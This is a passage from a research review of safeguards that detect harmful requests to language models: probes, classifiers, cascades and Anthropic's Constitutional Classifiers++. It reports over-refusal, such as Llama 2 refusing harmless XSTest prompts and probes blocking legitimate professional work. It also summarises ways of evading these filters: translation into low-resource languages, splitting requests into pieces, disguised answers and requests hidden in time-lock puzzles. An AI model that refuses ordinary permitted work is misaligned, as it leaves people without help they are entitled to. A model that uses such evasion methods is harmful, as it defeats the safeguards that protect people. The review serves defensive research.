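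Translation is an extreme form of rewording because it can change every word of a request and still keep the meaning. This makes it a good test for probes, whose supporters argue that a model's activations represent meaning and not just wording.

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, ran this test on three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using harmful and harmless requests in 23 languages. They grouped the languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages. Ten high-resource languages, such as English and Chinese, each make up more than 1% of it, while six low-resource languages, such as Swahili and Khmer, each make up less than 0.1%.

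The models themselves refused an average of 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages but only 43.9% in low-resource ones. They may have been too weak in the low-resource languages to represent those requests as harmful, or they may have represented the harm but still did not refuse.

To tell these apart, the researchers used only the ten high-resource languages to compute a direction from the average harmless request to the average harmful one. They then scored the low-resource requests along it. Harmful requests still tended to score higher than harmless ones, with an AUROC above 0.85 for most languages and far above chance even for the worst. The models therefore had usable information about harm in many cases where they still answered the request.

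But harmful requests scored lower in the low-resource languages, so a detector with a fixed threshold can miss more of them. Suppose that harmful requests in English score between 8 and 12 and harmless ones between 0 and 4, and a developer sets the threshold at 6. If harmful requests in Khmer score between 4 and 8 and harmless ones between −2 and 2, the probe still ranks every harmful request above every harmless one. Its AUROC in Khmer is 1.0, but it misses about half of the harmful requests at that threshold. In Khmer, a threshold of 3 would catch them all with no false alarms.

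A developer can use a few labelled examples to set the new threshold. Aziz and colleagues found that one or two harmful and one or two harmless requests in the target language often improved the results. Using those examples to adjust the existing direction's threshold usually worked better than using them to find a new direction for that language.

The team also built a slightly more flexible probe, which uses ten directions in place of one, and tried it on a low-resource language after calibrating it on a different one:

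| Model | Harmful requests refused, high-resource languages | Harmful requests refused, low-resource languages | Probe's F1, calibrated on the same language | Probe's F1, calibrated on another low-resource language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.5% | 70.3% | 91.2% | 90.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 85.6% | 28.8% | 84.3% | 79.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.5% | 32.5% | 80.4% | 62.8% |

For Gemma, examples from one low-resource language were almost as useful as examples from another. For Llama, they were much less useful, so a developer might need labelled examples in every language.

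The difference between the models was also clear on two outside test sets, MultiJail and IndoSafety. The researchers measured balanced accuracy, which gives harmful and harmless cases equal weight:

balanced accuracy = (D + 1 − F) / 2

The scores combine the detection rate and the false-positive rate, and guessing gives 0.5. With one example from the new test sets, the best probe on Gemma scored 0.933 on MultiJail and 0.902 on IndoSafety, while the ten-direction probe on Llama scored 0.765 and 0.713. Without any examples, the Llama probe scored 0.653 and 0.560.

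Even the best score, 0.933, is too low for a probe that screens all traffic on its own. If its error rate were the same on harmful and harmless requests, the probe would catch 93.3% of the harmful ones and wrongly flag 6.7% of the harmless ones, or 67,000 in every million.

When the probe flagged a request, Aziz and colleagues pushed the model's activations further along the harmful direction, which makes a refusal more likely. With 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples per language, the refusal rate rose from 43.9% to 67.2% for harmful requests in low-resource languages, and from 9.8% to 12.7% for harmless requests.

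The probe had correctly flagged 67.8% of the harmful requests that Qwen still answered, so a monitor that blocked flagged requests would have stopped them. The figure was 50.3% for Llama but only 6.3% for Gemma.

These results suggest that probes can detect the same meaning despite large changes in wording, at least in some models. But the requests were not written to fool the probe, and the researchers do not claim that their method withstands hostile prompts.

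### Trained classifiers and prompted language models

Developers of trained classifiers usually deal with rewording during training. Anthropic's researchers, for example, added paraphrases and translations to the training examples for the Constitutional Classifiers. This penalises a classifier for treating two versions of the same request differently. It works best for the kinds of rewording the developers included, although the second of Anthropic's two systems also blocked most unfamiliar kinds of jailbreak.

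A classifier that reads the model's answers has the further advantage that an answer must contain the dangerous information to be useful, however the question is worded. The attacker also has only indirect control over how the model phrases that answer. This protection is weaker if the attacker can get the model to disguise its answer, which is one reason Anthropic trained the input classifier to block attempts to set up a code.

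The tests on Gemini give the most direct comparison between a probe and prompted language models. The probe that Google DeepMind's researchers selected missed about twice as many of the story rewrites as Gemini 2.5 Flash, but fewer of the known jailbreaks. A detector's score on one kind of rewording is therefore a poor guide to its score on another. The detectors also had different false-positive rates, so part of these gaps may come from where each threshold was set.

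A language model that classifies requests using a written policy has to understand each request and judge whether the policy covers it. Language models are good at understanding paraphrases, so this kind of classifier may handle reworded requests best, and Flash's lead on the story rewrites supports this a little. But a story can make it less clear whether the policy covers what someone is asking for.

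### A proof that some filters must fail

Published filters have mostly failed against attackers who adapt to them, as work by Nasr and colleagues, which Maiorano cites, illustrates. Ball, Gluch and colleagues asked whether this is a problem that better engineering could solve. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, which appeared in 2025, they prove that for some language models no fast filter on prompts can work. The main result relies on four conditions:

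- The filter has less time to compute than the model it protects. Most filters meet this condition, because developers want screening to be cheap.
- Time-lock puzzles exist. A time-lock puzzle is a message that anyone can create quickly but nobody can read without a set amount of computation, even with many processors working at once. Cryptographers have good candidates but no proof that they are secure.
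- The model will work out a request hidden in such a puzzle and then answer it. The proof constructs a model that does this. It does not show that any model in use today would.
- Harmless prompts are varied enough for a hidden request to pass as one of them.

Under these conditions, someone can write harmful prompts that the filter can't tell apart from harmless ones. If D is the detection rate on those prompts and F is the false-positive rate, then

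D ≤ F + ε

where ε is too small to matter in practice. A filter that flags 1% of harmless prompts would catch about 1% of the hidden requests, which is no better than flagging prompts at random. Lowering the threshold doesn't help, because the false-positive rate rises as fast as the detection rate.

This is because the model has time to solve the puzzle and the filter doesn't. Training the filter on more examples or writing a better policy would not change this. Ball and colleagues also prove a related result, in a narrower setting, for filters that read a model's answers. They conclude that filters outside a model can't by themselves make it safe, and that the model's own judgment has to be part of the solution.

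Like Cohen's proof about viruses, this result gives no error rate for the cases people actually write. Many people who ask for something dangerous will ask plainly or copy a known jailbreak, and a filter can stop them even if a cleverer attack exists. A filter can also slow attacks and give the provider time to suspend the attacker's account.

The proof does not rule out a filter that gets as much computing time as the model, although running one would roughly double the computation for each request. It also does not rule out a probe, which doesn't count as an outside filter because it reads activations the model has already computed. If the model has decoded a hidden request, those activations may contain its meaning, but the proof does not show that a probe could find it there or that an attacker couldn't disguise the activations too.

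The result is a bigger problem for a cascade whose first stage is a small text filter, because any request the filter classifies as harmless never reaches the detector that uses more compute, however capable that detector is.

### A fair comparison

The existing studies can't show which kind of detector withstands rewording best, because attackers put very different amounts of effort into defeating each one. Maiorano's phrase filter faced one automated round of paraphrasing, and the probes in the translation study faced no attacker. The first version of the Constitutional Classifiers faced thousands of hours of attempts by people who could win money. If those attackers had only a few partial successes, that may be a better result than a small drop in score on a test nobody was trying to beat.

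The detectors also differed in their false-positive rates. The first Constitutional Classifiers system was hard to get past, but it also refused 44% of ordinary traffic. If one detector catches 60% of reworded requests with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and another catches 85% with a rate of 5%, the second isn't necessarily more robust. The first might also catch 85% if its developer lowered its threshold until its false-positive rate reached 5%.

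A fair test would set every detector's threshold on the same sample of ordinary harmless traffic, for instance so that each flags 0.1% of it. Phrase filters have no threshold to adjust, so researchers could match the other detectors to the filter's false-positive rate. The test would also include reworded harmless requests, in case a detector catches reworded dangerous ones by flagging anything phrased unusually.

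In a fair comparison, attackers would get the same requests, hours, number of attempts, feedback and rewards for each detector. Different people should attack the detectors in different orders, since anyone who has spent a week on one will be better prepared for the next. An attempt should count as a success only if graders who don't know which detector was in place judge that the guarded model's answer actually gives the harmful help. That would exclude rewordings that get past a detector only because they have lost their meaning.

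The most useful result would be a curve for each detector, showing the share of requests that attackers got past it within one attempt, ten attempts, and so on up to the maximum allowed. Two detectors might do equally well against a single paraphrase but differ greatly after attackers have worked for a day. The first point on the curve matters most to a company worried about casual misuse, while a company worried about a well-funded group needs to see the end of the curve.

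## Do detectors recognise harm, or only what sounds harmful?

Besides rewording a harmful request, researchers can test a detector by changing the harm while keeping most of the words. "How can I kill a Python process?" is about closing a computer program, but it is worded almost the same as "How can I kill a person?" A detector that flags both is probably responding to the word "kill". Such a detector may still catch many harmful requests, but its false alarms will mainly affect people with good reasons to discuss dangerous subjects, such as nurses who ask about overdoses or engineers who analyse malware.

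A matched pair is one harmful and one harmless request that share a topic and most of their vocabulary. A detector that uses only topic and vocabulary will score both requests about the same, so its AUROC over many pairs will be close to 0.5.

Researchers also need a word-only baseline, a classifier trained on the same examples as the probe but using only the words of each prompt. If the probe has an AUROC of 0.99 and the baseline has 0.98, the test doesn't show whether the probe recognises harm or only vocabulary, because vocabulary alone almost separates the two classes. This comparison matters most for probes, since the main argument for them is that activations represent what a request means.

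### Two collections of harmless prompts that sound dangerous

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 harmless prompts, written by hand, that resemble harmful ones in ten ways, such as through figures of speech, video games and questions about history. The researchers made small edits to produce 200 harmful counterparts, as in the pair about killing a process and killing a person.

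Röttger and colleagues built XSTest to find chatbots that refuse harmless requests. Meta's Llama 2, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the harmless prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. It treated a question about where to buy a can of coke as a request for drugs. The researchers attribute these refusals to "lexical overfitting", meaning that the model was too sensitive to particular words. They also warn that XSTest is better at revealing a weakness than at ruling one out, so a good score doesn't show that a system handles harmless prompts well in general.

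*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) is much larger. It used a language model to write harmful prompts and then rewrite each one into harmless prompts that other models might refuse, such as a question about how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. Three language models voted on whether each rewrite was harmless, and about 80,000 passed. A harder subset contains roughly 1,300 of these that several leading models refused, and a separate set contains about 650 prompts that the voters judged harmful.

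These labels are less reliable than XSTest's. In a check against expert labels, the voters passed 16% of harmful prompts as harmless. Cui and colleagues calculate that if 10% of the prompts were harmful before the vote, 1.8% of those that passed would be harmful. That would be about 1,400 of the 80,000. Models refuse harmful prompts more often than harmless ones, so mislabelled prompts may be more common in the hard subset.

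### Removing the harm and keeping the phrasing

The best-known criticism of probes comes from Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*. They trained probes on one collection of harmful prompts and one of harmless prompts, using seven models from three families. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from the same collections.

They then tested the probes on three unfamiliar collections and report that accuracy fell by 15 to 99 percentage points. In their detailed results, the probes lost 56 to 99 points on two harmful collections, and the worst caught none of the prompts in HarmBench. On a harmless collection they lost only 4 to 21 points, so the probes mostly classified unfamiliar prompts as harmless. Part of this may be a threshold problem like the one in the translation tests. Each probe also had only one source of harmful examples, whereas Fomin's held-out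 probes had many and lost much less accuracy.

A word-counting classifier reached 84% to 100% accuracy on the familiar collections, with most results above 95%. High accuracy on these collections therefore did not show that the probes had learned to recognise harm.

Wang and colleagues changed the prompts in two steps to find out what the probes had learned. First, GPT-4o replaced the harmful content with something harmless and kept the grammar and length, so that a request to make a bomb became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged between 63% and 92% of these prompts, so the form of the request was enough to trigger a flag even without harmful content.

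In the second step, GPT-4o paraphrased the cleaned prompts. The content stayed harmless and only the phrasing changed, so any improvement had to come from the phrasing. The probes now passed 83% to 100% of the prompts. The table shows one typical case, a probe on Llama 3.1 8B with prompts from the AdvBench collection:

| Version of the prompts | Content | Phrasing | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | harmful | typical of the collection | 99.5% |
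| Cleaned | harmless | typical of the collection | 20.6% |
| Cleaned and paraphrased | harmless | changed | 96.0% |

The experiment is convincing about these probes, though some cleaned prompts may have been odd. Replacements were supposed to sound like the original words, and the instructions included "lauder clothes" as a substitute for "launder money". A probe might flag nonsense for reasons unrelated to its phrasing.

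It is less convincing as evidence about probes in general. The training data contained few harmless prompts in the style of the harmful ones, so training did little to discourage the probes from relying on style. They also relied on vocabulary, flagging 40% to 80% of XSTest's harmless prompts. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) describes a similar failure, in which most probes flagged questions about strategy in Plague Inc., a video game about spreading a disease. A probe that took more of the surrounding conversation into account correctly classified some other harmless exchanges that had misled ordinary probes.

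Wang and colleagues argue that the models do understand harm, because three of them classified 96.5% to 100% of prompts correctly when asked directly. If so, the problem is how the probes use the activations. But that test used the same harmful and harmless collections, which differ greatly in wording. Wang and colleagues did not ask the models about the cleaned prompts, which would have been more informative.

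### Probes against words on XSTest and OR-Bench

In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on XSTest, where alarming words appear in both harmful and harmless prompts. Each test held out one type of harmless prompt together with its harmful counterparts. The baseline, the best of several text-only classifiers using sequences of three to five characters, had an AUROC of 0.728 on XSTest. The probes scored 0.15 to 0.20 higher.

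The same comparison on OR-Bench, which played no part in training, was less favourable. The baseline's AUROC there was 0.640:

| Probed model | Probe's AUROC, XSTest | Lead over text, XSTest | Probe's AUROC, OR-Bench | Lead over text, OR-Bench | Harmless but alarming prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.15 | 0.747 | 0.11 | 29% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.908 | 0.18 | 0.669 | 0.03 | 35% |
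| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.17 | 0.702 | 0.06 | 42% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.20 | 0.840 | 0.20 | 29% |

The last column gives the share of the hard OR-Bench prompts that each probe flagged at its default threshold. The probes flagged at most 3% of ordinary instructions unrelated to danger, and 59% to 81% of the harmful prompts. They therefore partly distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones that sound dangerous, but would still block about a third of the latter.

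The largest model's probe kept its full lead on OR-Bench, so reliance on surface cues varies between models. Four models are too few to show that size is the reason. Mislabelled OR-Bench prompts could also explain some of the apparent false alarms.

Choosing a better threshold in advance would not have been easy, because one that caught 90% of the harmful prompts in XSTest caught only 19% to 34% of those in OR-Bench.

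Tsatsos also tested whether a probe still works after developers train the model further. Each base model had two successors, a chat model and a reasoning model made by distillation (training on text that a stronger model wrote). The further training rotated the "safety direction", which runs from the average harmless prompt to the average harmful one, by 17 to 35 degrees. But when Tsatsos applied the old probe to the new model's activations, its AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest and −0.015 to +0.053 on OR-Bench.

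Geometry explains part of this. A probe measures only the part of an activation vector that lies along its own direction. If the safety direction turns by θ and nothing else changes, the old probe keeps cos θ of the distance between the two classes. For 30 degrees that is 87%, and losing the other 13% would lower an AUROC of 0.91 only to about 0.88. The probes on the distilled models kept more, 88% to 98%, perhaps because part of the rotation was into directions the probe doesn't measure.

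This is useful to an auditor who doesn't want to collect new labels for every release. But a probe that responds to alarming language can keep working after further training just as well as one that responds to harm. The thresholds were also less stable than the rankings. On the distilled models, the same probes flagged 38% to 68% of the OR-Bench prompts, which sound alarming but are harmless.

### Harmful and legitimate work on the same topic

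XSTest's harmless prompts are usually easy for a person to recognise, since people know that killing a Python process hurts no one. Legitimate work on a dangerous subject is a harder case. Schwarz wrote criteria for pairs of requests that share a topic and are framed similarly, had language models draft the pairs, and reviewed each one by hand. The main set, Twin-70, has 70 pairs.

The probes used class averages from 100 AdvBench requests and 100 ordinary instructions. The threshold was set so that about 95% of a separate group of harmful requests would score above it. The probes for five models had AUROCs of 0.996 to 0.999 on a broad test, but only 0.701 to 0.860 on Twin-70. With the thresholds unchanged, the probes caught 94% to 100% of the harmful requests but also blocked 69% to 99% of the harmless ones, including 69 of 70 for Llama 3.1 8B.

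In the broad test, the probes blocked at most 1.2% of XSTest's 250 harmless prompts, but this doesn't prove that they ignore alarming words. The harmful prompts came from AdvBench, so the two sets differed in source and style as well as in harm. XSTest is a matched test only when researchers also use its harmful counterparts.

The harmful half of a Twin-70 pair scored higher than its partner in 83% to 93% of pairs. A threshold can still fail, because the same one applies to every pair. Suppose a harmful request about malware scores 7 and its harmless partner 5, while a harmful request about locks scores 4 and its harmless partner 2. The probe orders both pairs correctly, but a threshold low enough to catch the harmful request about locks also blocks the harmless one about malware. When Schwarz chose new thresholds using some of the pairs and tested them on the rest, the average of the miss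 rate and the false-positive rate was still 23% to 33%.

Other ways of training on the same broad data moved the errors around. The table shows results on Twin-70 with thresholds chosen before the test:

| Detector and training data | AUROC | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, class averages, broad data | 0.701–0.860 | 94–100% | 69–99% |
| Probe, fitted boundaries, broad data | 0.799–0.893 (logistic regression) | 20–67% | 0–21% |
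| Word and character counts, broad data | 0.535–0.567 | 73–79% | 66–80% |
| Probe, adjusted class averages, larger and more varied data | 0.943–0.974 | 87–97% | 13–26% |

The word-only classifiers performed close to chance, so the probes had learned something beyond vocabulary even from the broad data. The probes in the last row, which covers three of the models, were trained on about 3,000 requests from 43 harmful and harmless categories, with none from Twin-70, and corrected for the way activations normally vary. However, on three other sets of pairs they caught only 56% to 91% of harmful requests and wrongly blocked 5% to 14% of harmless ones.

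Schwarz uses the term "Entanglement Wall" for cases where a probe ranks examples well on broad data but makes persistent errors on matched pairs. Three of the five main probes met this definition under criteria fixed in advance, and the other two gave mixed results.

### What training on matched pairs can and cannot fix

The same paper partly answers its own criticism. When probes were trained on some Twin-70 pairs and tested on the others, their AUROC rose to 0.980–0.995 and the average of their two error rates fell to 4–11%. The activations therefore contained the distinction, but the probes had not learned it from the broad training data. Probes trained on Twin-70 also scored 0.930–0.982 on two other sets of pairs.

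But a word-counting classifier trained on the same pairs had an AUROC of 0.955, and in a separate comparison Schwarz found no clear advantage for activations over text alone. There must still be regular differences in wording between the harmful and harmless halves, perhaps because language models drafted them. A probe trained on such pairs could learn those differences instead of harm. The matching is also open to dispute, because an automated judge agreed with 94% of the harm labels but rated the two halves as having the same kind of request frame in only 72% of its assessments.

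Developers of text classifiers use matched pairs too. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a classifier whose training data includes 155,769 harmless "twins", each of which keeps the topic and much of the alarming vocabulary of a harmful prompt but changes its purpose. Training on the twins discourages the classifier from relying on keywords. But because all the twins take the viewpoint of a defender or a scholar, the classifier could learn a new shortcut and treat a scholarly tone as a sign that a prompt is harmless.

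Some harmful requests are worded exactly like harmless ones, and a detector that sees only the request can't distinguish them, however good its training data is. For example, two people might send the same request to analyse a malicious program, one during an authorised investigation and the other while planning an attack. Schwarz suggests that safety systems should also use verified information about a user's role, ownership and permissions. Claude Code's auto mode had a similar problem when the command to cancel a job looked the same whoever owned it.

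### Harm or the model's plan to refuse

A probe could also have learned to detect when the monitored model is about to refuse, rather than harm itself. Harm and refusal usually occur together, so a probe that detects either one scores well on ordinary tests. But when a jailbreak gets the model to comply, harm occurs without refusal, and this is when a monitor is most useful.

Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, separated the two with prompts on which models disagree. Take the prompts that exactly one of models A and B refused. Let π_A be the chance that A's probe scores a prompt A refused above one A answered, and define π_B in the same way for B. Then compute

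Π = π_A + π_B − 1

Π would be 0 if both probes measured the same property of the prompt, because the prompts that A refused are the ones B answered, and a probe that predicted A's refusals would get B's wrong to the same degree. Π is positive when each probe follows its own model's behaviour. For comparison, Π was about 0.45 to 0.49 when calculated from each model's probability of starting its reply with a refusal.

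The team tested 15 models on reworded, persuasive and jailbreak-style prompts. At the last token of the user's request, the probes' scores were largely independent of each model's decision, but the probes were not very good at detecting harm. Word counts ranked prompts better than Latent Guard, an established probe based on class averages, on every model. Other probes roughly matched text classifiers trained on the same examples.

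The probes applied just before the model's reply caught 44% of harmful prompts, compared with 32% for the model's own refusals at the same false-positive rate. But these probes largely reflected the model's decision about whether to refuse. Part of their apparent lead arose because the researchers' phrase matching had counted refusals in unusual words as answers. Mishra and colleagues therefore found no position where a probe was both independent of the model's decision and clearly better than text alone.

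Even a perfect judgement about a request isn't enough to predict whether harm will follow. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) examined 41,944 exchanges with seven open-weight models and found that at least 93% of the responses to prompts labelled malicious were safe. Blocking a malicious request that the model would have refused anyway has little downside. But blocking a harmless request that was wrongly labelled malicious denies the user an answer without making anyone safer.

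### Agents: reading the situation

For agents, the surface cues include where text appears in a session. Probes can check the output of an agent's tools for prompt injections, and the usual test compares moments when the agent has just read an injection with other moments from the same attacked sessions. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) showed that this test is too easy, because a classifier given only seven numbers describing the position in the conversation and the length of the text reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98.

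They built stricter comparisons. A "clean twin" is the same moment in a session without the injection. A "look-alike" has the attack's formatting around a harmless notice. They then trained the same kind of probe with and without such cases as harmless examples. The table gives the median share flagged across six models at the default threshold:

| Case | Familiar applications, standard training | Familiar applications, matched cases added | New applications, standard training | New applications, matched cases added |
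|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twins (harmless) | 59% | 17% | 39% | 6% |
| Look-alikes (harmless) | 95% | 11% | 81% | 10% |
| Instructions to a human reader (harmless) | 81% | 33% | 58% | 15% |
| Attacks in plain text (harmful) | 97% | 96% | 89% | 58% |

Matched training removed most of the false alarms. It also reduced false alarms on instructions meant for human readers, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop, even though no probe had trained on such instructions. But in new applications, the probes missed many more plain-text attacks at the default threshold.

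Each kind of matched example mainly fixed the shortcut it targeted. Adding only clean twins cut false alarms on clean twins from 57% to 22% but left those on look-alikes at 89%. Adding only look-alikes cut false alarms on look-alikes to 12% but those on clean twins only to 37%. Kale and Vishwanath report that the same data also helped a filter that reads only text, so the problem isn't limited to probes.

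A monitor would be more valuable if it could warn of a harmful action before the agent took it. *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action* (Fomin, David and LeVi, ICML 2026) tested three ways of doing this, each on a different model, and none worked reliably.

One study used a direction that perfectly separated a fine-tuned coding model from the original (AUROC 1.0). In 342 cases, the researchers started an unsafe answer and the model continued it, but the score never crossed the threshold.

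Another study used probes on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. The probes identified the subject area of a prompt almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.999. The best probe for predicting what the model would do next had an AUROC of 0.801 and was only 5.1 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the more common outcome. In five of six combinations, probes trained in one subject area gave no benefit in another.

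The last test looked for emotional concepts in the activations of a model that could choose to commit blackmail. The scores made sense as descriptions of the scene. But when two versions of the scenario began with the same text, their activations were indistinguishable until the versions first differed, so a probe reading them before that point has no basis for predicting that the versions will end differently.

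These negative results cover only three methods, and an AUROC of 0.801 is well above chance. A probe that recognises a dangerous situation could still help decide which sessions need closer monitoring, but its output shouldn't count as evidence that the agent is about to do harm.

### What would settle the question

The strongest test would use matched pairs for both training and testing, with different people or models writing the training and test sets. Otherwise a detector can succeed by learning how one author distinguishes the harmful half of each pair. The pairs should include legitimate professional work as well as figures of speech, because probes that passed XSTest's harmless prompts failed on professional work.

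Researchers would train a word-only baseline on the same pairs and report its scores next to the detector's. If the baseline does well on the new pairs, the answer can be predicted from the wording alone, and the test needs better pairs. For agents, a second baseline should use only position, length and formatting. Thresholds should be set on ordinary harmless traffic, as in the tests proposed earlier.

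Requests whose harm depends on authorisation need a separate test that gives every detector verified records of who is allowed to do what. Without those records, a detector lacks the information to judge such a request, so a wrong verdict isn't evidence of how well it recognises harm.

The same pairs could test trained classifiers and policy-reading classifiers, which have been tested in this controlled way less often than probes. If a detector caught most of the harmful halves and passed nearly all of the harmless ones, while the word-only baseline stayed near 0.5, that would be strong evidence that it recognises something close to harm. The probes trained on Twin-70 come nearest to this standard, with AUROCs of 0.930 to 0.982 on other sets of pairs, but the same researcher reviewed all of those sets under the same criteria.

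## Do different detectors miss different things, and does combining them help?

Companies that guard a powerful model rarely rely on a single detector. They might run a probe on every conversation and a text classifier on some, and expect each to catch some of what the other misses. How well this works depends on how often both miss the same attack, and developers seldom publish that figure.

### The arithmetic of two detectors

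Developers can let either detector block a case, so that a harmful case gets through only if both miss it. Or they can build a cascade, in which the second detector checks only what the first has flagged and the system blocks only the cases that both flag.

When either may block, the share of harmful cases that gets through is

joint misses = m₁ × q

where m₁ is the share that the first detector misses and q is the share of those misses that the second detector also misses. In a cascade, a miss by either detector lets the case through, so

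cascade detection rate = 1 − (m₁ + m₂ − joint misses)

If each detector misses 10% of harmful cases, the results are:

| How the misses overlap | Missed when either may block | Caught by a cascade |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors (q = 10%) | 1% | 81% |
| The second misses half of what the first missed (q = 50%) | 5% | 85% |
| Both miss exactly the same cases (q = 100%) | 10% | 90% |

Detectors with different weaknesses therefore help when either may block, but lower the detection rate of a cascade.

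A cascade helps by reducing false alarms. Suppose the first detector wrongly flags 10% of harmless cases and the second wrongly flags 1%. If these errors are independent, the cascade flags only 0.1% of harmless cases. If the first detector also wrongly flags every harmless case that the second does, the cascade flags 1%, the same as the second detector alone. If either detector could block a case on its own, the two together would flag between 10% and 11% of harmless cases.

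Developers can recover some of the lost detections by lowering the first stage's threshold. A false alarm at that stage only leads to another check, so it can flag far more traffic than a detector that refuses requests directly. If the first stage caught 99% of harmful cases, the second caught 90%, and their errors were independent, the cascade would catch 89.1%.

Lowering the first threshold also raises the cost. The average cost per case is

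C = c₁ + e × c₂

where c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the two detectors and e is the share of traffic that the first one escalates. If the first detector costs a hundredth as much as the second and escalates 5% of traffic, the cascade costs 6% as much as running the second detector on everything. Almost all traffic is harmless, so e depends mainly on the first detector's false-positive rate.

Claude Code's auto mode, the pairing of a probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the training-data filter in *Deep Ignorance* are all cascades. A single probe can also work as a cascade. The flexible probe that Oldfield and colleagues tested on WildGuardMix starts with an ordinary linear score and adds terms for combinations of activations only if that score is uncertain. This performed about as well as calculating every term and took little more computation than a linear probe. But if the probe treats any probability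 below 10% as clearly harmless, it won't calculate the extra terms for a harmful prompt that the linear score puts at 5%.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (January 2026), by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic, is the most detailed public account of a combined system. It describes the successor to the company's earlier system, which used one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the model's answer. The researchers first looked for attacks that still worked on the earlier system.

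Two kinds of attack did. In one, the attacker splits a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces and has the model reassemble them. In the other, the attacker gets the model to disguise its answer, sometimes so well that nobody could understand it without reading the prompt.

Both kinds of attack tend to make the model less capable. On a test of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, but 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another. The researchers found this difference between attacks worrying because it suggests that attackers could find versions that do less damage to the answers.

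The team replaced the two classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and then judges the reply together with it as the model writes. A disguised answer is easier to recognise when the classifier can also see the request for the disguise. The exchange classifier used about 50% more compute than the old pair because a larger model was now reading the replies.

**Adding a cascade.** To reduce compute, the team put a classifier about a third the size of the main one in front of it. The smaller one checked all traffic and escalated about 10%. With the main classifier's compute as c₂, the formula gives ⅓c₂ + 0.10c₂ = 0.43c₂. The first stage accounts for about 77% of that total, matching the share reported in the paper. The new system used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier. A newer main classifier with more efficient software accounts for a threefold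 reduction by itself, so the cascade contributed a factor of about 1.8.

Most of the remaining compute went to screening everything, so the team replaced the first stage with a linear probe, which needed less compute. They trained it on the activations from every layer of the guarded model. Probes that used fewer layers missed more attacks.

### Training a probe to judge unfinished replies

The probe has to score the exchange after every token, but each training label describes a whole exchange, and harmful exchanges often begin harmlessly. If two exchanges share the same opening and only one later becomes harmful, an ordinary loss would push the probe towards predicting a 0.5 probability of harm throughout the opening, although nothing in it is dangerous.

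The researchers made two changes. They first averaged the probe's raw score z over a sliding window of M tokens:

z̄_t = (z_t + z_{t−1} + … + z_{t−M+1}) / M

The window is M = 16 tokens long. If one token scores 20 and the other 15 score −3, the average is about −1.6, so a single odd token does not raise an alarm. The windows in Google DeepMind's selected probe serve a similar purpose. In use, Anthropic's probe keeps a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because this requires storing only one number.

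The second change was to weight the loss towards the positions where the probe gives its highest scores:

L = Σ w_t · L_CE(y, σ(z̄_t)), where w_t = exp(z̄_t/τ) / Σ exp(z̄_u/τ)

Both sums run over all token positions with a full window. L_CE is the cross-entropy loss, and τ, which the researchers set to 1, controls how strongly the weights favour high scores.

In a harmful exchange where 500 early positions have an average score of −4 and 50 later ones have a score of 3, the early positions together get less than 1% of the weight, so the probe is penalised very little for scoring the opening as harmless. In a harmless exchange with 540 positions at −4 and 10 at 3, the 10 mistaken scores get about 95% of the weight, so the probe is penalised heavily for them. This weighting suits a system that stops a reply at the first alarm.

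Each change reduced the number of successful attacks, and using both worked best. The combination also did better than training on the running maximum, including the blended version from Anthropic's earlier output classifier.

### The final system

In the final system, the probe checks every exchange and escalates suspicious ones to a text classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The text classifier does not make the final decision alone. The system combines the two scores:

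z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

Suppose the system blocks anything with a final score above 0. If the probe gives an escalated exchange a score of 2 and the classifier gives it −1, the result is 0.65 and the system blocks it. If the classifier instead gives it −4, a stronger indication that the exchange is harmless, the result is −0.7 and the system lets the reply continue. Averaging lets a strong score from one detector outweigh a weaker score from the other, which a rule based only on yes-or-no verdicts can't do.

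Anthropic ran this system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month in a shadow deployment, which usually means recording a system's verdicts without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic and needs almost no computation itself, so the system's average computation is about 0.055c₂, roughly an eighth of the earlier cascade's. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports about 1% added computation for a system that guards Claude Opus 4.

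Anthropic tested each system by paying people to attack it, a practice called red-teaming. Participants tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers counted a high-risk vulnerability when a single attack got answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer.

| System | Vulnerabilities found | Red-team queries | Vulnerabilities per thousand queries | Relative cost | Real traffic refused |
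|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.01871 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.00885 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 0.00878 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and text classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.00505 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The final system uses about 40 times less compute than the exchange classifier and about 29 times less than the original pair.

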